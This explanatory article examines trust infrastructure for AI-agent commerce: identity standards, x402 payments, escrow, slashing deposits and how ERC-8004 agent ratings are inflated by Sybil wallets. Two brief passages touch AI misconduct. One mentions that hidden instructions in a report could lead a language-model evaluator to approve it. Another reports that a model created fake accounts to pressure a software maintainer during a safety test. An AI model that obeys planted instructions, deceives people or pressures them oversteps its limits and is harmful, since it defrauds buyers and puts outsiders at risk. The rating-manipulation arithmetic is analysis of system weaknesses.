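Supporters of blockchains reply that these identities don't work well across companies. *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, a newsletter from the blockchain investment firm a16z crypto, argues that agents lack a common way to prove whom they represent and what they may do, and that merchants will keep blocking them until one exists. Chan and colleagues partly agree, writing that an OAuth token works for one service and can't connect an agent's activity across several counterparties.

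A blockchain is only one possible answer to that problem. An agent can carry a verifiable credential from one company to another if both can read the format and find the issuer's key, which may be on an ordinary website. A blockchain makes the record less dependent on any one host, but a merchant still has to trust the issuer to accept the credential.

### Official standards work

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began its work on the subject in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, the centre asked, among other things, how companies should identify agents and what information an identity needs. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. The centre has published a summary of the comments,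 is still accepting more, and plans a project to demonstrate agent identification and authorisation. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidance on protecting login and access tokens from misuse.

The bicycle shop's problem is outside the project's initial scope, which excludes managing access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may cover it (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). The law firm's list of standards under consideration includes OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP, but no blockchain standard. The shop's situation is harder because agents on the open internet have no common authority, whereas a company can set rules for its own agents and a group of companies can agree on shared ones (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). NIST's August post also describes consumer agents as a greater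 challenge than agents inside a company. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity at its recent San Francisco meeting. Flanagan, who followed the sessions, reports that OAuth's client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. She adds that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She thinks deciding when to use the new mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as building them.

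## Payments, escrow and deposits as incentives

A credential can show that the purchasing agent is allowed to spend four dollars of the shop's money, but it doesn't move the money or give the seller a reason to do the job well. Several payment protocols now let agents pay each other without a person approving each purchase. To encourage good work, blockchain developers propose holding the payment until someone approves the result, or requiring a deposit that the seller loses if it cheats.

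### Paying with x402

The most widely used of these protocols is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It revives the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had lain dormant for decades. Buyers usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. Coinbase's *How x402 works* sets out the sequence, which for the shop's report would run as follows:

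1. The purchasing agent requests the report from the analysis agent's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and states the price, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
3. The purchasing agent signs an authorisation to transfer four dollars to that address, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles blockchain payments for sellers, to check the authorisation.
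5. If the check succeeds, the server produces the report.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
7. The server sends the report and confirms the payment.

The purchasing agent needs a wallet but no account with the seller. According to the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the money. It passes on a transfer that the buyer has already signed, so it can't raise the price.

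The seller does the work before the money arrives, so a buyer could empty its wallet between the payment check and the transfer and leave the seller unpaid. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists five security requirements for x402, including that every delivery must match a confirmed payment, and identifies five classes of flaws in the protocol and the software built on it. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) checked working facilitators against eight security rules and found widespread violations, which led to serious failures in verifying and settling payments.

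The buyer takes a different risk, because the purchasing agent pays the four dollars before it can read the report, and the sequence has no step for rejecting bad work. This matters little for a ten-cent price lookup, since a dissatisfied buyer can stop buying. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, also lets a buyer pay in small amounts. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the buyer puts money into a channel and signs small vouchers as the service arrives. That helps only if the buyer can judge each piece on delivery, and the shop may not discover for weeks that its report blames the wrong suppliers.

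### How much of the traffic is real trade

The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that more than 87% were for less than ten cents. These totals are weak evidence of how much agents buy from one another.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the money went after sellers received it. They classed 21% of the payments, carrying 54% of the value, as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times. Another 64% of payments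 stayed inside groups of wallets with a common source of funds or a suspiciously similar address pattern. Some of these could be a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't purchases between independent parties.

Inflating the payment count costs an operator almost nothing, since the facilitator pays the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments incurred only about $356,000 in fees. Operators also have a motive, because public rankings order services by number of payments. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, the daily count fell sharply, although some of the biggest campaigns were winding down in the same weeks.

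The same study could only place genuine trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no detectable link to them, and the upper figure includes everything not provably fictitious.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of that remainder, between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The estimate could be too low, because the tests classify a wallet that keeps paying one fixed price as an ordinary script, and many agents may buy that way.

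Looser definitions give much larger figures. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every August payment with the same technical form, and found that almost all the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. x402 leaves no record of delivery on the blockchain, so none of these totals shows whether a seller delivered anything.

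### Escrow and a disputed job

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. Agents have often traded without it. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million for deals made without escrow or verification between agents on Virtuals, a platform for creating AI agents. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a smart contract for escrow. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, who decides whether the provider gets paid.

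Suppose the shop wants an analysis of five years of deliveries for $400. Its purchasing agent creates a job that names the analysis agent as provider, names an evaluator and sets a deadline of Friday noon. Once the two agents agree on the price, the purchasing agent pays $400 into the contract and can't withdraw it on its own, which protects the provider while it works. On Wednesday the analysis agent sends the report directly to the client and submits the report's hash to the contract.

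The purchasing agent finds that the analysis agent read the dates the wrong way round, so the report blames the wrong suppliers. The analysis agent replies that nobody specified a date format. Only the evaluator can now settle the dispute before the deadline. It checks a sample of rows, rejects the report and records a hash of its reasons, and the contract returns the $400 to the shop. The analysis agent gets nothing for its computing costs, even if half the report was sound and the shop keeps using that half. It can't appeal, because the draft makes the evaluator's rejection final and provides no other dispute procedure.

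If the evaluator had approved the report, the analysis agent would have received the $400 less any fees, and the contract would have given the shop no further remedy. If the evaluator had done nothing until Friday noon, anyone could have triggered a full refund. A dishonest client can therefore gain by paying the evaluator to do nothing until the deadline.

The draft also lets the client act as its own evaluator. This avoids paying a third party to judge a four-dollar job, but the client could then take the report and still reject it. With a separate evaluator, even a satisfied client can't release the money itself. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion on Ethereum's developer forum objected to this restriction, arguing that letting the client release payment would be faster and more private in the usual case, where nobody disputes the work.

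The evaluator's pay can also distort its verdict. In the example code published with the draft, the evaluator collects a percentage of the price only if it approves the work. At 5%, it would earn $20 for approving the $400 report and nothing for rejecting it. One team testing an evaluator has replaced the percentage with a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs, according to its post in the *ERC-8183* discussion. The example code also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, so both sides have to trust the administrator if the code is deployed unchanged.

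### Deposits and slashing

Escrow puts only the price of the job at risk. A seller can also lock a deposit, or stake, in a smart contract and lose some or all of it if the contract receives a finding of misconduct. This penalty is called slashing.

Suppose a seller gains g by cheating on a job, and the buyer catches a cheat with probability p. A caught cheat loses both the gain and the deposit S. The average gain from cheating is then (1 − p)g and the average loss is pS, so cheating loses money on average when

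pS > (1 − p)g

If a seller could save $10 on a $20 report by running a cheaper model, and buyers catch one cheat in twenty, cheating loses money on average only if 5% of the deposit exceeds 95% of $10, which is $9.50. The deposit must therefore be more than $190, or more than $200 if a caught seller can keep the $10.

Locking up $190 to earn $20 is a serious obstacle for a small seller, who must have the $190 to begin with. The lost interest is small, about 18 cents for a week at 5% a year. An honest seller also risks losing the deposit to a mistaken verdict. If 1% of honest jobs end in a wrongful slashing, the seller loses an average of $1.90 a job, nearly a tenth of the price.

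Large sellers need a smaller deposit per job. Suppose one seller runs fifty such jobs at once behind a single deposit and cheats on all of them. It can expect to keep $475, and there is a 92% chance that at least one buyer catches it and it loses the deposit. A $190 deposit wouldn't deter this, but one of about $515 would. That comes to roughly $10 a job, compared with $190 for a newcomer with a single customer. The contract would have to hold the deposit until buyers have had time to check all fifty reports.

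These sums leave out future business. A seller with regular customers may lose far more than its deposit if those customers leave, which is one reason some proposals treat payment histories as reputation data.

### Who tells the contract what happened

A smart contract can access only its own blockchain and what people submit to it, so someone has to report whether the analysis was good.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes a contract that checks a cryptographic proof of completed work and pays automatically, so the two agents need to trust only the code and the blockchain. This suits jobs where a program can define success, such as factoring a large number, but no such proof can establish that a report judged the suppliers fairly. ERC-8183 also allows this kind of payment, since the evaluator can be a smart contract that checks a proof.

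An evaluator who judges such a report can make mistakes, collude with one side or take a bribe. If the evaluator is a language model, the report might contain hidden instructions to approve it. The seller of a worthless $400 report could pay the evaluator a $100 bribe and still profit. By the same deterrence formula, if bribery is detected 5% of the time, the evaluator's deposit must exceed $1,900 to make a $100 bribe unprofitable on average.

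A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion proposed requiring such deposits from evaluators, making new evaluators wait before they take cases, and assigning cases at random, with each evaluator's chance of selection proportional to their deposit. This would prevent the client from picking a friendly evaluator in advance. But somebody who controlled 30% of the deposits would judge about 30% of the cases, which might include their own.

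A jury reduces the damage that one bad evaluator can do. If each juror is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Three jurors at a dollar each would cost three dollars, which is most of the price of the shop's four-dollar report. The gain in accuracy disappears if all the jurors run the same language model and misread the dates in the same way. Appeals to a larger jury can correct some errors, but they add fees and keep the money locked up longer.

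BNBAgent SDK, the first live implementation of ERC-8183, refers disputes to UMA's Optimistic Oracle, according to Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores*. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless a challenger posts a bond in time. If someone challenges it, holders of UMA's token vote. Undisputed cases avoid the cost of a vote, but the voters can be wrong. In March 2025 they settled a bet on the prediction site Polymarket as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, before it had done so. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the rules but paid no refunds.

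Random audits avoid the cost of judging every job. Suppose an auditor charges $20 to redo a $20 report and always detects cheating, which nothing else can detect. The seller still gains $10 by cheating undetected.

| Share of jobs audited | Deposit must exceed | Average audit cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 | $0.20 |
| 5% | $190 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $40 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $10 | $10.00 |

Frequent audits let sellers with little capital take part but make every job more expensive. Services that stake money on repeated computation face the same trade-off. The auditor also needs a reason to be honest, which may mean another deposit and someone to check the auditor. The news site CryptoSlate lists staking and cryptographic proofs among the possible ways to back an evaluator's judgement, but notes that none is yet a settled standard for agent commerce.

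### Bittensor and the problem of copied scores

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work with its own token, TAO. It consists of subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or training a model. Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it. A formula combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more tokens staked, and the result determines how newly created tokens are divided among the participants. Validators whose scores differ from the consensus earn less, which is supposed to discourage careless or corrupt scoring.

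But a validator could read other validators' scores on the blockchain, submit a copy and collect its reward without testing any miner's work. Bittensor's developers call this weight copying. They responded by encrypting new scores for a while, so that copiers can see only old ones. Copying still works in a subnet where the ranking of miners seldom changes, because old scores are good enough there.

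Stake can also affect rewards more than the quality of the work does. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed all 64 subnets active at the time and found that stake overwhelmingly determined rewards, and that both were concentrated among few participants. Paying validators for agreement leads them to agree, which they can do without knowing whether a miner's answer was correct.

### Whom a penalty reaches

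When a contract slashes the analysis agent's deposit, the money almost always belongs to the agent's operator. According to Digital Bytes, no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so liability falls on people or companies. The loss gives the operator a reason to fix the agent, supervise it more closely or withdraw it, which is probably the main way deposits improve an agent's behaviour.

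The penalty affects the agent itself much less directly. Xu argues that an agent cannot be "fined in any meaningful way". Losing $190 from a wallet doesn't make a language model more careful. The deposit might affect its behavior if its instructions mention the deposit, or if developers have trained it to avoid such losses. Neither helps much if the agent misreads a date or if hidden instructions have taken over its task. The deposit can still compensate the shop in those cases if the contract pays it to the victim.

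An operator can also limit how much it can lose. If the analysis agent holds only its $190 deposit and leaks a delivery file worth $5,000 to the shop's competitors, the contract can take only the $190. The shop would have to sue the operator for the rest, if it could identify the operator. There might be nobody to sue if the agent funds itself and has no owner.

Xu suggests that agents without money could stake their reputation, so that a default would damage their record. Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, proposes a similar idea, AgentBound Tokens. Each agent would hold a non-transferable token that served as its identity, recorded its conduct over time and acted as collateral for risky work. A trading agent might stake a token certifying its compliance with market rules to get real-time stock exchange data. If it manipulated prices, the system would slash its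 stake, and would bar it temporarily for repeated offences. A panel of human validators could review contested penalties.

Since nobody can sell such a token, its value lies in the access it gives. Losing it hurts an operator only if a replacement is expensive to obtain. Otherwise the operator can register the same model under a new name, with a clean record. Chaffer also suggests that an agent could lease its safety certification to others while remaining liable for their conduct, which would let a poor performer benefit from another agent's record. Proposed safeguards include limiting how much any one party can stake and gradually reducing the influence of agents that stop contributing. Someone would still have to establish that the trading agent had manipulated prices. Chaffer calls the framework "purely theoretical" and leaves its feasibility to future research.

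## Public ratings of agents and how they are manipulated

The prospect of losing customers deters cheating only if new customers can find out how a seller treated earlier ones. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry is a record of ratings for this purpose. Anyone can read it, and almost anyone can add a rating for a few cents or less.

### What a rating contains

Suppose the purchasing agent rates its four-dollar report 88 out of 100. It sends the registry the analysis agent's number, the value 88, the number of decimal places (zero) and a tag, such as "quality", to show what the value measures. The contract records the sender's address as the client. The contract stores only whole numbers, so a client sends 99.77 as 9977 with two decimal places. Readers recover the original figure by dividing the value by ten to the power of the number of decimal places (Quicknode, 2026).

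Clients can post measurements as well as opinions. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives developers examples like these:

| What the client measures | Result | Value | Decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.77% | 9977 | 2 |
| Share of successful requests | 89% | 89 | 0 |
| Response time | 560 milliseconds | 560 | 0 |
| Revenue | $560 | 560 | 0 |

The client can also add a second tag, the address of the service it used, and a link to a file with further details, along with the file's hash. The contract stores the value, decimals and tags where other smart contracts can read them. The rest goes into the public log, which search sites can read but smart contracts can't. A client can revoke its rating, which then stays visible but no longer counts. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, for instance to show that the seller gave a refund or to label the rating as spam.

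A reader of the registry chooses which clients' ratings to include and can also select a tag, and the contract returns the mean of the matching ratings. An agent therefore has no official score. If three clients gave the analysis agent 92, 88 and 60, a reader who includes all three gets 80, and a reader who distrusts the third client and excludes its rating gets 90.

### Who may rate an agent

In Ethereum's first draft, an agent that accepted a task gave the customer permission to rate it afterwards. The agent could not withdraw this permission. One of the designers explained on Ethereum's forum that this was deliberate, because agents would otherwise have had a reason to withdraw it after every bad rating. The second draft required the customer to submit a permission signed by the agent's owner or operator, and limited scores to between 0 and 100.

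The permission requirement didn't prevent self-praise, since a dishonest operator could grant permission to its own wallets. The operator could also refuse permission to customers it expected to complain. One group of developers asked on the forum for the requirement to be removed, arguing that it discouraged feedback without solving the Sybil problem.

The deployed contract has no such requirement. It bars only the agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent, and an operator can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and posting the rating from there. Dissatisfied customers can now post ratings without the seller's consent, but so can a competitor that has never hired the analysis agent. The deployed version also dropped the earlier limits on scores, so a client can enter any whole number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

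Xiong and colleagues, whose survey of registered agents also covered 155,300 ratings, asked whether a buyer could rely on an agent's average rating when somebody has a motive to distort it. They set four conditions for relying on it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, and nobody should be able to move the average at will with a few dishonest ratings. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify. Manipulating the average must also cost more than the manipulator stands to gain. They concluded that the registry met none of these conditions.

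### Values on different scales

The contract does not account for units or scales when it averages values. If one client rates the analysis agent 4 out of 5, another rates it 90 out of 100 and a third records a response time of 560 milliseconds, the average across all tags is 218.

On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. Software can easily exclude such values. Quicknode's search site, for example, calculates scores only from values between 0 and 100 whose main tag is on its list of score-like tags.

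Mixed scales within that range are harder to detect. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some clients apparently rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be a very good mark or a very bad one. The tag "reachable" is supposed to take 1 for yes and 0 for no, but some clients entered numbers as high as 65. On Base, all 2,946 values tagged "trade" are 0, which appears to mean "no", but an average across all tags would count them as the worst possible marks.

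The same agent can also have different scores on different blockchains. The study found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all of them averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their averages on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The two sets of averages were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Some of these agents may really have served customers differently on the two chains, but a buyer who checked only one chain could be misled.

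### How few ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, so the ratings add up to nm. A new rating of v raises the number of ratings to n + 1 and changes the total to nm + v. An attacker who wants to move the mean to a target t therefore needs (nm + v)/(n + 1) = t. Solving for v gives

v = (n + 1)t − nm

If the analysis agent has nine ratings averaging 95, a competitor can cut the average to 50 with a single rating of −355, which brings the total from 855 (9 × 95) down to 500 (10 × 50). The agent can attach a response, but this doesn't change the average, and only the competitor can revoke the rating.

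A long record offers an agent little protection, because an attacker can enter a larger number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. An agent would need roughly 10³⁷ ratings before the number required exceeded what the contract can accept.

The data contain little sign of this attack. Xiong and colleagues found only 20 negative values on Base and none on BNB Smart Chain. Readers can defeat it by ignoring any value outside the expected range, and the second draft's limits would have prevented it.

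If readers do ignore such values, an attacker can still post several ratings at the maximum, M. Adding k of them gives a total of nm + kM across n + k ratings. The mean reaches t when nm + kM is at least (n + k)t, which rearranges to k(M − t) ≥ n(t − m). The attacker therefore needs

k = n(t − m)/(M − t), rounded up to a whole number

Suppose the analysis agent has four ratings averaging 80 and its operator wants to reach 90. The formula gives 4 × 10/10 = 4, so four fake ratings of 100 are enough. The eight ratings then total 720, for a mean of 90. Reaching 95 would take twelve fake ratings. An attacker can also lower an average by adding zeros. The competitor that needed one rating of −355 would now need nine zeros to bring nine ratings averaging 95 down to 50 or less.

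When rating values are capped, honest ratings make an average harder to inflate, because the number of fakes needed grows in proportion to them. An agent with 400 ratings averaging 80 would need 400 perfect fakes to reach 90. But few agents have that many ratings. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Among tags that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

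Such a small number of ratings would be a weak guide even if nobody cheated. An agent that does 80% of its jobs well has a 41% chance of getting four good ratings in a row, and one that does only half its jobs well still has a 6% chance. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, a buyer needs many honest ratings before the average is useful. A developer on the forum argued that this variation means ratings can't work for agents at all, but that seems too strong, since a restaurant's cooking varies too and its reviews are still useful.

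### Ratings without evidence of a job

A client can use the linked file to cite a payment, an A2A task or an MCP tool as evidence of an interaction. Xiong and colleagues found no such evidence declared for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Clients may have hired an agent without documenting it, so the researchers also looked for payments. They checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone USDC through the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

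The other 95% of ratings aren't necessarily false. A reviewer might have paid in another currency, used a free service, or paid from one wallet and posted the rating from another. Some useful ratings don't require a purchase, such as those from a monitoring service that tests whether an agent's server responds. But a buyer who sees a score of 100 usually can't tell whether it came from a customer, a monitoring service, or the seller using a second wallet.

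A cited payment doesn't prove that a rating is genuine either, because the contract never checks it. A client could invent a payment or cite somebody else's. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and Xiong and colleagues suspected that Sybils had written 713 of them. But they also matched 669 of the 770 to real transfers on the blockchain, so at least 612 of the suspicious ratings cited real transfers.

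One possible explanation is that the study wrongly suspected genuine customers. Another is that operators paid their own agents through wallets they controlled, much as the fictitious x402 payments circulated among related wallets. Reviewers may also have copied the details of other people's payments. A payment record would be stronger evidence if the registry confirmed that the reviewer had paid the agent it was rating, but it still wouldn't show that the two were independent.

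### Cost and gain

The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90, so Xiong and colleagues treat these fees as the median cost of an attack.

To estimate what an attacker might gain, they added up the x402 payments that each agent on Base had received, counting only payments they could match to a specific agent. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating on Base. The mean was $16.74.

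This comparison is rough because an agent's revenue isn't the same as an attacker's profit, and some of the payments may be as artificial as the ratings. The estimate also leaves out payments that went through escrow or to a wallet shared by several agents. Still, a rating costs so little that the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure. The operator of a useless analysis agent could post 500 perfect ratings on Base for about $1.35 in fees and recover the money with its first $4 sale. The operator wouldn't need 500 wallets, because the contract accepts repeated ratings from the same client. The study found one client on Base that had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

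The operator profits only if buyers consult the ratings. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether manipulated scores have led anyone to choose a bad agent or lose money.

### Reviewers with a common source of funds

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay a transaction fee. To find possible Sybils, Xiong and colleagues identified the address that first sent each reviewer this currency. They then traced the money further back, so if address A first funded B, and B first funded C, they placed all three in one family. They also combined families across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They treated reviewers in the same family as probable Sybils.

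| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain without any score. Among agents that also had ratings from reviewers the study didn't flag, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged reviewers had been inflating scores. It rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base.

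Some groups of reviewers seem unlikely to be independent customers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 wallets never sent another transaction. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder posted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.

Another group, 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain with a common funder, wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of that chain's total. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of these ratings and often used the tag "personality". Their motive is unclear, since someone trying to promote an agent would presumably give it more than 70. The ratings could come from an automated test of agents' conversational style, in which case the reviewers would be coordinated but not necessarily dishonest. A buyer should still count their ratings as one opinion at most.

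#### How the method could mislabel honest users

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner buys ether on a cryptocurrency exchange and withdraws it to the purchasing agent's new wallet. A bakery in another city does the same for its own agent. The exchange may pay both withdrawals from a single address, which would give the two wallets the same first funder. If both agents later review a seller, the method would place them in one family, although their owners do not know each other.

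The study excludes smart contracts as first funders because they may be shared infrastructure, but it describes no similar exclusion for exchanges' wallets. This could matter most on Base, which the exchange Coinbase developed, because many users there probably fund their first wallet by withdrawing from Coinbase. Unrelated people could also look like one party if an application gives thousands of new users a few cents each for fees, or if a company funds separate agents for separate customers.

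The method can also miss Sybils. An operator could fund its wallets through several exchange accounts that pay from different addresses, or through a smart contract, as the operator of the 80 wallets on Base did. The researchers found that group by tracing each funding transaction to the person or program that triggered it. The rule used to produce the table's figures does not include this step.

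The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious funding link. They could be far too high if a few exchange wallets account for many of the links, and readers can't check this from the published totals.

Evidence unrelated to funding also suggests that ratings come from few independent sources. By about the end of November, the analytics site ASPERN had read 911,582 ratings, 34% of them written by ten addresses. Of 236,802 rated agents, 92% had exactly one rater. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that ratings on Ethereum came mostly from ordinary key-controlled accounts and that registered agents there rarely rated one another.

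As with registrations, one address can represent many users. A developer of business payment systems reported on the forum that a regulated custodian often holds the key that signs a company's payments and ratings. But if an agent has only one rater, its score reflects at most one opinion, unless that rater is such a custodian.

### The designers' reply

The designers never claimed that the raw average was trustworthy. In the second draft, they already acknowledged that Sybils could inflate the reputation of fake agents. They wrote that the registry's contribution was to "make signals public and use the same schema", and predicted that many others would build reputation systems on top, including ratings of the reviewers themselves. In an early forum discussion, one of the designers said the main reason for leaving this work to others was that people would never trust an agent based on a single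 rating. They would always combine ratings and weight them by each reviewer's reputation, which the designer said is difficult to do on a blockchain.

This is a reasonable defence of the open format. A buyer with an urgent job may care about response time, while an investor may care about revenue, so a single compulsory scale would discard useful information. Publishing everything also lets outsiders investigate. Xiong and colleagues could collect every rating, trace the reviewers' funding and recalculate the scores without the designers' permission. A marketplace that kept its reviews in a private database could prevent such a study or hide how many reviews it had deleted.

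The reply also answers part of the criticism of averages. The deployed contract calculates an average only if the reader supplies a list of reviewers, and the specification warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A rating of −355 doesn't affect the average if the reader leaves its author off the list.

But because the purchasing agent is dealing with strangers, it has no obvious way to draw up that list. It could query the contract for every address that has rated the analysis agent and submit them all, which would satisfy the requirement but include every fake. A participant in a later forum discussion suggested treating a score as unreliable unless it has more than ten distinct sources and the number of sources is more than 30% of the number of ratings. The operator who submitted one rating from each of 500 wallets would easily pass this test.

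Scoring services could apply better filters, but they can't recover evidence that nobody recorded. If a rating doesn't identify the job it was about, a service can't reliably work that out later, and payments on the blockchain often don't help. Of the 669 real payments cited in ratings on Base, 668 went into one escrow contract shared by all the jobs on a marketplace run by Virtuals. The deposits carried no job number, and the addresses that later received the money didn't match the agents' registered wallets, so there was no reliable way to link a reviewer's payment to the rated agent.

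A filter also can't supply honest ratings where none exist, so if the funding method is even roughly right, a perfect scoring service couldn't score most rated agents on Base. The designers' reply shows that they anticipated manipulation and never meant buyers to rely on the raw average, but the current ratings still aren't usable. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems the designers expected hadn't yet emerged.

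The critic on Ethereum's forum who objected to the name "Trustless Agents" also objected to the standard's opening description, which refers to dealing with agents "without pre-existing trust". The purchasing agent still has to trust somebody's judgement about which reviewers are genuine. If most buyers rely on the same scoring service, that service will be able to determine whether a seller succeeds, much as a central marketplace can. However, competing services can use the same public data, as competing search sites do.

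## Ways to make reputation harder to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to how the registry summarises ratings. They haven't built or tested these changes, but simple arithmetic shows roughly what each would achieve.

### Simple repairs

The registry could report the median, or middle value, instead of the average. If nine customers have rated the analysis agent between 93 and 97, a competitor's single rating of −355 would cut the average to about 50 but leave the median in that range. An attacker needs about as many ratings as all the honest customers together to control the median completely.

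Fake ratings can still shift the median cheaply by smaller amounts. If four honest ratings are 70, 75, 85 and 90, three fake ratings of 100 raise the median from 80 to 90. Raising the average to 90 would take four. Most agents have so few ratings that an operator on Base can usually outvote the honest customers for a cent or two in fees.

Capping each reviewer's influence would leave the client that rated one agent 1,181 times with a single vote. However, its operator could regain the lost votes by submitting each rating from a different wallet. Some AI models create fake accounts themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic's model did so to pressure a software maintainer during a UK AI Security Institute test.

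The registry could also accept ratings only from wallets that have paid the agent, and give more weight to larger payments. This would protect sellers from sabotage better than it would protect buyers from inflated scores. A competitor would have to buy a report before posting a bad rating, but the analysis agent's operator could pay its own agent $400 from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

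Counting reviews by the person or organization behind them, rather than by wallet, would address the problem more directly. Xiong and colleagues suggest treating wallets as one reviewer if they share a source of funds or a verified identity. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's funding group. But grouping wallets by funding source can lump together unrelated customers of the same exchange, and verifying identities requires something like proof of personhood.

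### Anduin

An operator gets back whatever it pays its own agents, but not what it pays an honest business. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from the research group of the stablecoin company Circle, uses this difference to rate sellers without reviews. The system calculates separate ratings for each buyer based on recent payments, starting from the sellers that the buyer already pays.

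Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a parcel-tracking service $4. Two other customers have paid both the tracking service and a seller that the purchasing agent is considering. In this five-participant network, each payment works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. Anduin's basic rating is the largest possible flow from the purchasing agent to the seller, through the tracking service and then the other customers.

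| Payment | Honest seller | Fraudulent seller |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to tracking service | $4 | $4 |
| First customer to tracking service | $8 | $0.50 |
| Second customer to tracking service | $1 | $0.50 |
| First customer to seller | $8 | $1,000 |
| Second customer to seller | $1 | $1,000 |
| Seller's rating (largest flow) | 4 | 1 |

The honest seller's customers are a bakery's agent and a florist's agent. Their pipes could carry $9, but the purchasing agent's own pipe carries only $4, so the rating is 4. The fraudulent seller's customers are two wallets that belong to its operator, so the $2,000 they paid the seller went from the operator to itself. That payment doesn't help the seller's rating, because the pipes between the tracking service and the wallets carry only $1 in total. If the operator split that dollar among 500 wallets, the flow would still be $1.

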